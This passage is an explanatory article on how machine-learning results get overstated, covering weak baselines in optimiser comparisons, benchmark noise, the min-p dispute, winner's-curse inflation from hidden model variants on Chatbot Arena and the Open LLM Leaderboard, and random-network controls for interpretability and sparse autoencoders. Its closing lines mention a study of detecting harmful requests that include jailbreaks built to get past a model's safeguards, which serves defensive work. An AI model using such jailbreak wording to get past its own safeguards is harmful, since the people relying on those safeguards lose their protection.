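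The threshold isn't that strict, either. In the 2013 survey of classification papers, only about a third of the new-method papers claimed better accuracy in general. The others claimed about the same accuracy as existing methods, sometimes with another advantage such as speed.

P-curve and z-curve are more promising, because they use only significant results and can handle methods with different true gains. They would still count a gain over a weak baseline as genuine, because the error lies in what the team measured, not in which papers are missing. If a new method beats a badly tuned baseline by ten points every time anyone runs the comparison, the result is replicable and its z value is very large.

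### Weak baselines

In *Improvements That Don't Add Up* (2009), Timothy Armstrong and colleagues collected a decade of published scores on standard test collections for search engines. Dozens of papers had reported improvements, often statistically significant ones, but the best scores had hardly risen. The baselines were often below the median of the systems originally entered on the same collections. Kevin Musgrave and colleagues found much the same in *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (2020), on programs that learn to judge how similar two images are. Recent papers had often claimed to more than double the accuracy of methods from a decade earlier, but when Musgrave's team ran old and new methods under the same conditions, the improvements were marginal at best.

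Researchers can exaggerate a method's gains without being dishonest. *Living Synthetic Benchmarks* (2025) quotes the statistician Bradley Efron, who warned that researchers can easily cheat by accident if they put less effort into "the dull old standard" than into their own method. Even award-winning papers have had their gains disputed. Schaeffer and colleagues cite a paper on training models without exposing private data, which won an award at ICML in 2022. Critics replied that a standard, widely used method already did better.

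In the most thorough recent check, *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tested ten alternatives to AdamW, the usual optimiser for training language models. They tuned the settings of every optimiser separately, including AdamW, and compared how much text each needed to reach the same performance. A 2× speedup means that an optimiser needed half as much text as AdamW.

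| Optimiser | Speedup its developers claimed | Speedup with equal tuning, smaller models | With 1.2 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soap | 1.4× | about 1.3× | about 1.1× |
| Muon | 2× | about 1.3× | about 1.1× |
| Mars | 2× | similar to AdamW (group average below 1.2×) | – |
| Cautious AdamW | 2× | similar to AdamW (group average below 1.2×) | – |
| Sophia | 2× | no more than 1.4× | – |

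Three of the study's four authors had helped to develop Sophia, so they were also checking a claim of their own.

Much of the discrepancy comes from a shared baseline. Several of the earlier papers had trained AdamW with settings taken from GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. When Wen and colleagues changed only the learning rate (how far the model moves at each training step), AdamW became up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million parameters. Giving every optimiser the same settings is also unfair. Lion, for example, works best with a weight decay (a setting that keeps a model's parameters small) of about 0.6, compared with about 0.1 for AdamW.

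A meta-analysis of the published claims would have produced a precise but wrong estimate. Of the ten claimed speedups that Wen and colleagues list, eight are 2×, one is 1.4× and one is 3×. The average is 2.0×, and the close agreement would look like good replication, but it would partly reflect the same mistake in several papers.

The advantage also shrinks as models grow, so the studies that use the least compute would find the largest speedups even without publication bias. Most experiments use small models because they take less compute to train. Even the 1.1× may overstate the practical gain, because it counts only the amount of text. The extra computation can make each step take up to about 10% longer, which could cancel the gain. On the other hand, the 1.1× could be too low, because the team extrapolated its settings for the largest models from smaller ones instead of tuning them directly.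 The developers of Kimi K2, a large Chinese model, also thought a version of Muon was good enough to train it.

Reruns can also disagree with each other. Semenov and colleagues ran a similar comparison at about the same time and found that Mars beat Muon, the reverse of Wen's result. Wen and colleagues think the main reason is batch size, the amount of text a model processes before each update. Semenov's most carefully tuned experiments used batches of at most 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), while Wen's used at least 400,000. A result obtained under equal conditions may not hold under different ones, and the best optimiser may depend on the hardware.

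### Gains smaller than the noise

Wen's team corrected unfair comparisons, while Hochlehnert and colleagues mostly studied how chance affects the results of methods meant to make small language models better at mathematics. They ran nine models 20 times each, changing only the random seed, and scores on AIME'24 varied by up to 15 points. They describe this variation as standard deviations of 5 to 15 points, but the upper figure must be something else, probably a range, because a score on 30 independently answered questions can't have a standard deviation above 9.1 points. Running the same model on different computers changed its score by up to 8 points, and adjusting how randomly it chose words changed the score by up to 15.

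Many of the methods used reinforcement learning, with rewards for correct answers. Open-RS, for example, had a reported score of 46.7% on AIME'24. Its starting point, a small model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, had scored 28.9% in DeepSeek's own tests, so the gain was about five problems out of 30. Under Hochlehnert's standard conditions, reinforcement learning applied to DeepSeek's models produced few or no statistically significant gains, and Open-RS's improvement did not replicate. Training on worked solutions gave more dependable results.

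Hochlehnert and colleagues also point out that the new methods' scores all lie within the spread of the original model's scores. This is weaker evidence than the significance tests. If single runs have a standard deviation of 6 points, the gap between two averages of ten runs has a standard error of only 2.7, so a 7-point gain could be statistically significant and still fall well inside the spread.

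Averaging ten runs removes only some of the uncertainty. Miller works through a case in which the questions range evenly from impossible to trivial. On a 30-question test, one run would then have a standard error of 9.1 points and an average of ten runs 5.8. Even infinitely many runs would leave 5.3 points, because the test has only 30 questions. This remaining error matters if the claim is that one model is better at mathematics, but not if the claim is only that it is better at AIME'24.

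### The dispute over min-p

A third rerun combines both problems. Min-p is a rule for choosing a language model's next word. It discards any word whose probability is below a set fraction of the most likely word's, then picks at random from the rest. Its developers reported that it produced better and more varied text than older rules, and ICLR selected their paper for a talk in 2025.

The reanalysis, which Schaeffer's team attached to its proposal for a refutations track, found that the original human evaluation had left out some of the collected data and used statistical tests incorrectly. After correcting these errors, the team found that people hadn't rated min-p's text as better or more varied. The team then reran the benchmark tests. The best of 50 tries will usually beat the best of five, even when the rules are equally good, so the team compared each rule's best score after the same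 number of attempted settings and found no advantage for min-p.

The developers responded by running a new human evaluation with a different task, scoring guide and version of the software. They also removed a claim about how many software projects used min-p. Schaeffer's team interprets the new evaluation as further evidence against the method. Since that team is one side of the dispute, an experiment by a third team would be more useful than another exchange between the two. But the omitted data and the unequal tuning are faults that anyone with the data and code can check.

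The great advantage of a rerun over a publication-bias correction is that it measures the size of a gain even when researchers don't know why the original claim was too high. But reruns are expensive, and researchers usually choose prominent methods, so estimating how exaggerated the average paper is would require rerunning a random sample.

### Does reusing a test set inflate the scores?

Two studies from 2019 found surprisingly little overfitting to widely used benchmarks. Thousands of researchers have developed methods on the same few benchmarks, checking their scores as they went, which in theory should gradually fit the field's methods to the quirks of those test questions.

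In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Benjamin Recht and colleagues built new test sets for two image benchmarks, ImageNet and CIFAR-10, by repeating the original procedures. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. But the models stayed in nearly the same order, and each point gained on the old test corresponded to a gain of more than a point on the new one. If researchers had been fitting their models to the old test, the newest models should have lost the most. Recht's team concluded that accuracy probably fell only because the new images were slightly harder.

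In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues looked at more than a hundred Kaggle competitions. Contestants could check their scores on one set of data as they worked, while a second set, used only once, decided the final ranking. Scores on the two sets mostly agreed.

These results are good evidence that ordinary reuse of a large test set does little harm, but we can't safely extend them to language models, whose test sets can be much smaller. ImageNet's usual test set has 50,000 images, so picking the best of 100 equally good models by their test scores would inflate accuracy by no more than about half a point. On a 30-problem test, the same choice could inflate it by as much as 21 points for models that truly solve 30% of problems. The same arithmetic applies when a company scores many private versions of a model and discloses one. Language models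 may also have seen the test questions in training, which is a more direct fault than reuse.

The evidence that language models are fitted to benchmarks is mixed. In 2024, Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI wrote more than a thousand new problems in the style of GSM8K. Some model families scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, but the leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that models trained with reinforcement learning did significantly worse on the 2025 AIME problems than on those from 2024. The 2025 problems may have been harder, but models trained on worked solutions held up better, which suggests that the reinforcement-learning models were partly fitted to the older test. A gain that persists on questions written after the model was finished is therefore much better evidence of improvement than a gain on an old benchmark.

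## How much can hidden model variants inflate a leaderboard result?

If a company privately scores 27 equally good variants of a model and publishes only the best score, that score will be about two standard errors too high on average, or about 1.3 if the variants' scores are moderately correlated. On Chatbot Arena, the best-documented case, this selective reporting probably inflates the published score by 10 to 20 points through luck. Outsiders can't tell how many variants a company tried, but they can calculate how many it would take for luck alone to explain a published lead.

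### Meta's 27 variants

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard run by a company called LMArena. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The leaderboard turns these votes into scores, using a formula in which the chance that model A beats model B is

1 / (1 + 10^((B's score − A's score)/400))

A lead of 50 points therefore means winning about 57% of the votes.

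Developers could also enter unreleased models under invented names, and LMArena published scores only for models that were later released. To identify these developers, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) ran a program for *The Leaderboard Illusion* that collected 5,864 battles between January and March 2025. The program asked the models who they were, and many responses named the developer. The team traced 64 private models to ten organisations, including 10 to Google and 27 to Meta, which was about to release Llama 4. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that handle images.

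A model's account of its own origin can be wrong, and two of Meta's 27 variants named their developer only once. However, LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes several of the paper's claims but not this count. A bigger gap is that Singh's team never saw the private scores. The evidence therefore shows that Meta had many variants to choose from, but not that it chose the highest-scoring one or how much it gained.

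Llama 4's LMArena score also came from a version customised to appeal to voters, not the one Meta released to the public. In a statement reproduced in Birchtree's *Meta got tricky with LLM benchmarks*, LMArena said Meta should have made this clearer. The score would have misled readers even if Meta had tested only one variant.

### The winner's curse

The winner's curse is the tendency of the best of several noisy results to overstate its true value. Suppose 27 variants have the same true score, and their measured scores are independent and normally distributed around it. If only the highest score is published, it will be on average 2.0 standard errors too high.

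On a fixed benchmark, variants of one model have correlated score errors because they answer the same questions. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) split the error in each score into a part shared by all the variants and a part specific to that variant. If the scores have correlation ρ, the second part has a standard deviation of √(1 − ρ) standard errors. The shared part moves every score equally, so picking the best variant inflates the result only through the second part. With a correlation of 0.56, an excess that would be 2.0 standard errors for independent variants falls to 2.0 × √0.44, or about 1.3 standard errors.

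| Equally good variants | Average excess if independent | With correlation 0.56 | With correlation 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 27 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 0.8 |

For models that score near 80% on GSM8K, where the standard error is 1.1 percentage points, the best score among 27 variants would be about 1.5 points too high if the variants' scores had a correlation of 0.56. Most of the inflation comes from the first few variants, and going from 27 to 100 adds less than going from 2 to 5.

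Each variant on Chatbot Arena takes part in its own battles. Yang and Chen estimated that the correlation between the Arena scores of models from the same company is close to zero, so the column for independent variants applies.

### How many points is this worth on Chatbot Arena?

Singh and colleagues simulated a company that tests 20 variants and found that the best score would be about 50 points above the average. (The paper's summary box gives about 100 points from ten variants, which seems to be left over from an earlier version.) They also ran two live tests. Many of the team work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard, and they entered one of those models twice under different names. The identical copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between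 them.

LMArena objected that the original simulation was unrelated to its leaderboard. The simulation drew scores from a normal distribution whose spread the researchers had chosen, and that spread determined the result. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note setting out the objection, adds that the simulation did not separate luck from real differences between variants. When LMArena simulated identical variants using real Arena data, the best of 50 gained only about 11 points after 3,000 votes. LMArena also pointed out that the uncertainty intervals of Cohere's two identical copies overlap.

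The two copies' intervals overlap, and the 17-point gap is only about 1.1 times its standard error. This doesn't contradict Singh's team, because a company that publishes only the higher score is exploiting chance gaps between identical models. The intervals imply a standard error of about 11 points per copy, so publishing the best score would gain about 6 points on average with two copies and about 22 with 27. LMArena's result of an 11-point gain for the best of 50 implies a standard error of about 5 points, which would make the best of 27 about 10 points too high.

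Most of the 50-point gain in Singh's simulation must come from real differences between the variants. The best of 20 draws is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so a gain of 50 points implies a standard deviation of about 27. If the scores had a standard error of 11 points, luck would account for about a sixth of the variance and about 8 of the 50 points. The other 42 points would reflect a real preference among Arena voters for the chosen variant.

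LMArena regards that part as a benefit, since a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. That is reasonable if the score is only meant to describe the released model, but less so if readers use the leaderboard to compare companies. A company that tests 20 variants can overtake a company that enters only one, even if the second company's models are better on average. LMArena says that any developer may test as many variants as LMArena's system can handle, and that it published its policy in March 2024. Singh and colleagues found no private models from academic labs, and Cohere learned of the practice only after asking about something else.

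The part of the inflation due to luck also shrinks on Chatbot Arena as new votes arrive. If a variant wins with 3,000 votes and then collects another 9,000, an excess of 11 points falls to about 3. If a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, LMArena planned to mark the released model's score as "provisional" until it had received 2,000 votes after its release. Singh and colleagues wanted a stricter rule that would require every private score to be published and limit developers to perhaps three variants at a time.

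Each privately tested variant also gives its developer more of the visitors' prompts, an advantage that fresh votes don't remove. When Singh's team trained a model on a mixture containing 70% Arena data, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena replied that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions marked by an AI judge, so the result may not carry over to human voters. If it does, the problem is that the model has been fitted to the test, which a correction for the winner's curse would not account for.

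AI judges also add noise, because their verdicts depend on which model does the judging and how the instructions are worded. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, estimates that a better-designed judging process would reduce the potential gain from gaming by about 43%. Yang and Chen report that, by his figures, the potential gain from 27 variants would fall from 56 points to 32.

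### How many hidden variants could a lead survive?

A benchmark with a fixed set of questions gets no fresh votes, so the excess stays in the score. Readers could correct for it if they knew the number of variants, but companies rarely disclose that number. Yang and Chen therefore ask how many hidden variants a company could have tried before its lead over a particular competitor stopped being convincing, much as Rosenthal asked how many unpublished null results it would take to cancel a finding.

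Their null hypothesis is that none of the company's variants is truly better than the competitor. The company has the best chance of a misleadingly large lead when all its variants are exactly as good as the competitor, because a worse variant is less likely to win by luck. The test therefore assumes that they are all equal. With scores measured in standard errors, the chance that the best of k variants leads by more than m is

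P(lead > m) = average over G of 1 − Φ((m − G)/√(1 − ρ_w))^k

Here ρ_w is the correlation between the variants' scores, and ρ_b is the correlation between a variant's score and the competitor's. G is the luck common to all the leads, including the competitor's luck, and it is normally distributed with variance 1 + ρ_w − 2ρ_b. For a given G, Φ(…) is the chance that one variant's lead stays below m. Raising it to the power k gives the chance that every lead stays below m, and subtracting that from one gives the chance that at least one exceeds m.

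Suppose ρ_w is 0.56 and ρ_b is 0.50. A lead of 1.64 standard errors would occur by luck 5% of the time if the company had tested one model. With 27 variants it would occur about 35% of the time. These are the leads needed to bring the chance back down to 5%:

| Correlation between the 27 variants | Lead needed (standard errors) | Equivalent number of independent tries |
|---|---|---|
| 0.86 | 2.31 | 4.8 |
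| 0.71 | 2.54 | 9.2 |
| 0.56 | 2.68 | 14.0 |
| 0.42 | 2.77 | 18.5 |
| Any (Bonferroni) | 2.90 | 27 |

The last row is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tries and is valid whatever the correlation.

For a published lead, the calculation can be reversed to find the largest number of hidden variants, k, for which the chance is still 5% or less at an assumed correlation between their scores. Yang and Chen plot this k for many correlations and call the result a sensitivity curve. If the curve is at 17 for a correlation of 0.56, the chance stays at 5% or less with up to 17 hidden variants whose scores all correlate at 0.56 or more.

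The assumed correlation has to be the lowest correlation between any two variants, not the average. If a company tests 20 near-copies and one very different variant, the average correlation may be high, but the different variant still gives the company an extra chance of a lucky score.

### Which correlation?

Pooling all the questions and checking how often two variants get the same ones right can give a badly misleading measure of their similarity if the leaderboard ranks models by something other than accuracy on the pooled questions. The Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly available models, averaged the accuracies on six benchmarks, giving each equal weight whatever its size.

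Yang and Chen trained five versions of a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and tested them on two of these benchmarks, GSM8K and MMLU. MMLU has 14,042 multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, more than ten times as many questions as GSM8K. The correlation was 0.90 across all the pooled questions, but only 0.46 between the averaged scores.

The difference arises because the smaller benchmark has the noisier score. GSM8K supplied 9% of the questions but 91% of the sampling variance in the average, and the versions' results on it had a correlation of only 0.40. Their MMLU results had a correlation of 0.94 but contributed only 9% of the variance. Weighting the two correlations by these shares gives about 0.45, close to the true figure. Using the pooled correlation would put the estimated excess for the best of 27 versions at 0.6 standard errors instead of about 1.5.

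The figure of 0.46 depends on how good the versions are and how they were trained. Further training had damaged some of the versions' arithmetic, and the results of weak versions agree less. In a larger group of ten, keeping only the best five raised the correlation from 0.29 to 0.43. Versions of a larger Qwen model trained on examples of good answers had a typical correlation of 0.56, compared with 0.81 for versions trained on preferences between pairs of answers.

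The result also depends on whether the calculation treats questions or subjects as the sample. Yang and Chen's main calculation treats the questions as individual draws from a large pool. When the calculation instead treated the 57 MMLU subjects as a sample of those a benchmark could cover, the correlation between the averaged scores rose from 0.46 to 0.92. Both choices are defensible, but they imply very different corrections. The first suits a reader who wants to know which model is better at these particular subjects, and the second suits one who wants to generalise to other subjects.

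### Auditing the Open LLM Leaderboard

Yang and Chen obtained 395 models' answers to 28,659 questions from the first version of this leaderboard. They tested 394 claims that a model was better than a neighbouring model from another developer in the ranking. The typical lead was 0.17 standard errors, and 391 of the 394 leads were below the 1.64 needed for statistical support, even before any correction for hidden variants.

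The audit's result is mostly about neighbouring ranks, where scores are bound to be similar because the board has nearly 400 models. Ordinary sampling error is enough to explain most of these gaps, so hidden variants are a minor worry there. The audit doesn't show that the leaderboard fails to separate models that are far apart.

Only the top three claims passed the uncorrected test. The third, with a lead of 1.81 standard errors, is no longer supported if the developer tried as few as three variants. The second, with a lead of 3.26 standard errors, still passes after a Bonferroni correction for 27 variants. Its sensitivity curve can't be calculated at a correlation of 0.56, because the formula doesn't apply when the scores of the model and its competitor correlate as strongly as these did (0.87).

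The first-ranked model led its competitor by about one percentage point, or 2.61 standard errors. Yang and Chen put this claim through a series of increasingly cautious calculations, because luck can affect more than the winning score:

| What the calculation allows for | Correlation needed to survive 27 variants | Variants survived at correlation 0.56 |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the best score | 0.689 | 17 |
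| Also, error in the winner's estimated correlation with its competitor | 0.756 | 13 |
| Also, error in the estimated standard error of the lead | 0.849 | 8 |
| Also, the largest differences between variants seen in public models | 0.939 | 6 |

Yang and Chen measured the lowest correlation within each of 12 groups of related public models and six groups they had trained themselves. The highest of these was 0.792. After the third adjustment, the lead would therefore survive 27 variants only if the variants were more alike than the models in any of those groups. With a correlation of 0.56, it would survive five variants under all four calculations.

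The Bonferroni correction gives a similar answer with much less work. A lead of 2.61 standard errors has a one-sided P value of 0.0045, and 0.05/0.0045 is 11, so the lead would remain significant at the 0.05 level with up to 11 variants, whatever their correlation. The simplest version of the curve raises this limit to 17 at a correlation of 0.56, but that requires an assumption nobody outside the company can check. Bonferroni is a good first calculation for an outsider, provided that the standard error is reliable.

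The number 27 comes from Meta's tests on a different leaderboard, and there is no evidence that the developer of this top model tried that many. It is not implausible, though. Organisations publicly submitted an average of six models each to the Open LLM Leaderboard, and 3.2% submitted at least 27.

On the leaderboard's second version, the first-ranked claim has a lead of 2.44 standard errors, which is not significant after a Bonferroni correction for 27 variants. The fourth-ranked claim has a lead of 3.01 standard errors and remains significant after every adjustment in the main audit. A lower-ranked claim can easily be better supported, because the size of the lead matters more than the rank.

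A sensitivity curve can't show how many variants a company tried. A company that tested one model would get the same curve as one that tested 50 if they published the same lead. A failed test means only that the lead is too small to rule out luck, so the model may still be better than its competitor.

The method also assumes that the company fixed its set of variants before it saw any benchmark scores. But a team may train each new variant to do better on the questions the last one got wrong. Each round can then fit the model more closely to the benchmark, and no value of k describes that process. Yang and Chen had no access to private development records, so they couldn't confirm the assumption for any of the 394 claims.

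### When the full search is known

A company that has kept its candidates can do better than a sensitivity curve. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studies searches for the best prompt or configuration for a given model. Its method, SIREN, starts once the search has produced a final shortlist. It takes questions that the search never used and splits them in half. One half determines how much weight each candidate gets, and the other half supplies the scores. SIREN does this for ten different splits and averages the results.

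Researchers tested SIREN with 11 openly available models on the mathematics and law questions of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. On average, the best candidate's score was 1.0 to 3.1 points above the reference value, depending on the subject and search method. SIREN's averages were within 0.2 points of that value.

This comparison makes the winner's curse look larger than it is, because SIREN reports a weighted average of the candidates' accuracies rather than the accuracy of the best one. The weights are proportional to e raised to the power of the accuracy, which makes them nearly equal. For two prompts with accuracies of 30% and 40%, the weights would be 47.5% and 52.5%, and SIREN would report about 35%. A company that used the better prompt would get 40%. The reference value follows the same weighting rule, so it is also below the best prompt's accuracy. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge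 that the differences partly reflect the choice of rule.

Another of their comparisons isolates the effect of luck better. They picked the best candidate on half of the questions, scored it on the other half, and averaged over ten splits. Lucky selection can't inflate this score, yet it averaged 0.1 to 2.3 points above the reference. The ordinary best score was only 0.7 to 0.9 points higher than this in all four sets of results. The winner's curse therefore probably added less than a point here, and slightly less if choosing on half of the questions tends to find a worse candidate.

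SIREN's guarantees hold for the final shortlist however the company arrived at it, as long as the final questions played no part in the search. SIREN can therefore handle candidates built from benchmark feedback, which Yang and Chen's method can't. A company that only wants to know how good its chosen model is can more simply score that model once on questions the company has never used. An outsider who sees only the winning score can't use either approach unless the company discloses its candidates or somebody can still run the released model on new questions.

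## Can interpretability results be audited this way?

Tests for publication bias would work on only a small part of interpretability research, because many papers report scores without a standard error or report only a few chosen examples. But interpretability researchers, unlike drug researchers, can run the same analysis on a network with random weights, which has learned nothing, as a control. In some published tests, the untrained network did about as well as the trained one.

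### What the papers report

An interpretability result is a claim about what a part of a neural network represents or does. The evidence usually comes from the network's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing a text. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of the text from these numbers, such as whether a film review is positive. A circuit is a small set of components that supposedly produces a certain behaviour, and its faithfulness score measures how well it reproduces that behaviour when researchers switch off the rest of the network.

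| Reported result | Effect size | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a probe | Accuracy minus that of a suitable baseline | Easy to calculate from the number of test examples, apart from variation between training runs |
| Faithfulness of an explanation | The score, but papers use different scales | Usually missing, and needs reruns with new prompts and seeds |
| Effect of changing an internal feature | Average change in the output, compared with changing some other feature | Easy to calculate if the paper gives results for each prompt |
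| Chosen examples | None | None |

A meta-analyst could pool results from probes, and from some experiments that change a feature, if the papers' baselines were comparable. Examples can suggest a hypothesis but can't be pooled.

Researchers also make many choices before they publish. A team that tries 26 layers, three ways of combining the words in a text and two metrics has run 156 analyses. If the network contains nothing relevant, about eight of these will be significant at the 5% level. The team may also choose which prompts to test and which examples to print. These choices are often sensible, but a reader who sees only the best layer can't correct for the other 25.

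### Searching thousands of features for one concept

The choice of feature matters most, because there are so many to choose from. Suppose a researcher wants to find the feature that represents anger and has 100 texts, half of them angry, and 73,728 features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) extracted that many from one layer of a small Google model. A feature classifies a text correctly if it is active on an angry text or inactive on a calm one. Now suppose that none of the features is related to anger, and that each has a probability of one half of being active on any given text.

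| Texts the feature gets right | Chance for one feature | Expected number among 73,728 |
|---|---|---|
| 59 or more (P < 0.05) | 4.4% | 3,267 |
| 65 or more | 0.18% | 130 |
| 70 or more | 0.0039% | 2.9 |
| 75 or more | 0.00003% | 0.02 |

On average, the best feature will be right on about 71 texts, which would look like a real discovery to anyone who didn't know about the search. This is the winner's curse with 73,728 candidates. Real features overlap and most are rarely active, so the numbers would differ.

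A Bonferroni correction would require at least 75 correct answers. Testing the chosen feature on 100 new texts would also show that its earlier accuracy was due to chance, because it would get only about 50 right. Using 1,000 texts from the start would reduce the best feature's accuracy to about 57%.

Testing a feature on new texts doesn't solve every problem. A feature that responds to the word "refund" might separate angry letters from calm ones in every batch of customer complaints. The correlation is real and will replicate, but the feature doesn't represent anger.

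### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what emotions the people were feeling. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain where the signal was significantly related to the photographs. The analysis had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has the same problem and a deeper one. Its simplest demonstration uses BERT, a Google language model, with all its weights set at random. The researchers fed it 300 sentences from film reviews and found activations that correlated with whether the review was positive. They deliberately didn't correct for multiple tests, and they don't expect these correlations to survive a correction. A probe trained on the same random network also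 did better than guessing, because even a random network gives each word its own consistent code, and a probe can learn which codes are common in positive reviews.

A correction for multiple tests can't remove that kind of result, so the paper proposes comparing the trained network with many random copies. Researchers run the entire analysis on each copy and calculate

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as high) / (1 + number of random copies)

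If three of 100 random copies match the trained network, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. Twenty copies are enough to get p below 0.05 if none of them matches the trained network.

The paper applies this test to three kinds of probe, with 100 random copies each. When probes read sentiment from the trained BERT, every layer easily beat guessing, but no layer was significantly better than the random copies. The advantage grew in the later layers, so the lack of significance doesn't prove that BERT learned nothing about sentiment. For parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random copies, and by much less than they beat a simple baseline.

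The last probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using the small model Pythia-160m. Here the random copies kept the trained word embeddings, the codes that represent each word before any further processing. These embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. Random layers reduced that to about 38%, while the trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and by the end the trained network was about 25 standard deviations ahead. Some results can therefore pass this control, which separates what the later layers add from what the embeddings already contained.

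A funnel plot needs many studies, and it can only suggest what the results would look like without selection. With a randomised network, researchers can measure what their method finds when there is nothing to find, even in a single study. If they picked the best of 26 layers in the trained network, they can account for that search by picking the best of 26 in every random copy. But they have to declare the whole search. If they also tried five other metrics and didn't mention them, an outsider who repeats the published analysis on random networks won't correct for those. Random networks also can't reveal papers that went unpublished.

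### When several explanations fit

*The Dead Salmons* also proposes treating every explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would state which questions about the network the explanation should answer, which explanations they considered and how they measured error. They would then report the uncertainty and compare the result with one from a randomised network. Researchers now typically report interchange-intervention accuracy, a common causal score, as a single number, although it comes from a limited sample of inputs and often from a partly random search.

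The deeper problem is that several incompatible explanations may fit equally well. In the paper's example, components A and B both copy an input that is either 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either component is 1. Switching off B leaves the output correct, so A alone appears to be a perfectly faithful circuit, and so does B when A is switched off. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help, because they are the same size. Forcing A to 1 when the input is 0 changes the output, which shows that a circuit containing only B is incomplete.

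For a meta-analyst, this means two papers can report different circuits, both with perfect scores, without any error or selective reporting. Averaging their scores would hide the disagreement. Resolving it requires a different experiment, not more data of the same kind.

One objection is that better interpretability methods would solve these problems without a statistical framework. The paper replies that many improvements so far, such as random baselines, are statistical remedies that researchers introduced one at a time. It exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to generate hypotheses. This is reasonable, but readers need to know which papers are exploratory, because they can easily mistake a striking example for a tested claim.

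### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are the best-tested case. An SAE is a small network that rewrites another network's activations as a combination of a few features:

activations ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ + b

Each d is a direction (a fixed pattern of activations), each z is how strongly the corresponding feature is active, and b is a constant. Training minimises the reconstruction error while keeping most z values at zero. In Korznikov's main experiments, an SAE rewrote 2,304 activations using 73,728 possible features, with 80 to 320 active at a time. Researchers hope each feature corresponds to one concept a person can understand.

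Researchers usually automate the scoring because they have too many features to score by hand. A language model reads texts that activate a feature and writes a description of it. A model then uses the description to predict which other texts, or which words in them, activate the feature. More accurate predictions give the feature a higher interpretability score.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised versions of the same models. They scored 100 features from each SAE. In many settings, the random models' scores were close to the trained models' scores, and for the largest model the curves overlapped. In a control where every word got a new random code each time it appeared, the scores fell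 to about chance.

Many features from the random networks responded to a single word, such as "trainers" or "tasks", so their responses were easy to describe and predict. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, and some of these still had accurate descriptions. Heap and colleagues measured this spread, which separated trained from random networks where the usual scores didn't. They conclude that a high average score isn't enough evidence of learned concepts, but explicitly don't claim that SAEs find nothing in trained models.

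The gap in scores between trained and random networks was wider in the smallest models, and Heap and colleagues cite an earlier study of one-layer models in which the scores distinguished the two well. They repeated the work with several random seeds only for the 70-million-parameter model, so it is hard to say how precisely they measured the gap in the larger ones.

Korznikov and colleagues kept the language model trained and randomised parts of the SAE instead. In one version, the directions stayed at their random starting values. In another, random weights determined what activated each feature. A more lenient version let the directions move during training, but only up to about 37 degrees from where they started. The figures below come from slightly different settings:

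| Measure | Fully trained SAE | Headline figure for the random baselines | Directions fixed at random | Triggers fixed at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variation reconstructed | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Interpretability score (guessing gives 0.50) | 0.90 | 0.87 | – | Above 0.7 for about 30% of features |
| Detecting a concept with one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.57 to 0.62 | 0.63 |

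According to the paper's summary, the baselines match fully trained SAEs. That is fair for the lenient version, but a direction that can turn by 37 degrees can get as much as 36% of its squared length from training. The strictly random versions did clearly worse at reconstruction and editing. But at detecting concepts, even fixed random directions matched the trained SAE at the same setting (both scored 0.70), so that test gives very little evidence about whether the SAE learned the right directions.

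The team also looked at the best features from its partly random SAEs. Some had appealing descriptions, such as "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals". A paper could print a page of such examples without showing that the SAE had learned anything about the model's concepts.

In a further test, Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features. All four SAE designs reconstructed about 71% of the variation, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, chiefly the most common ones. The fourth recovered 43%. The artificial features were independent of each other, unlike those in a real network. The team describes its results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a rejection of the method.

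### Do sparse autoencoders beat simpler methods?

An SAE could still be useful even if its features aren't the network's true concepts. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported trying to use SAEs to detect harmful requests. They trained probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from different sources, with new jailbreaks (wording designed to get past a model's safeguards).

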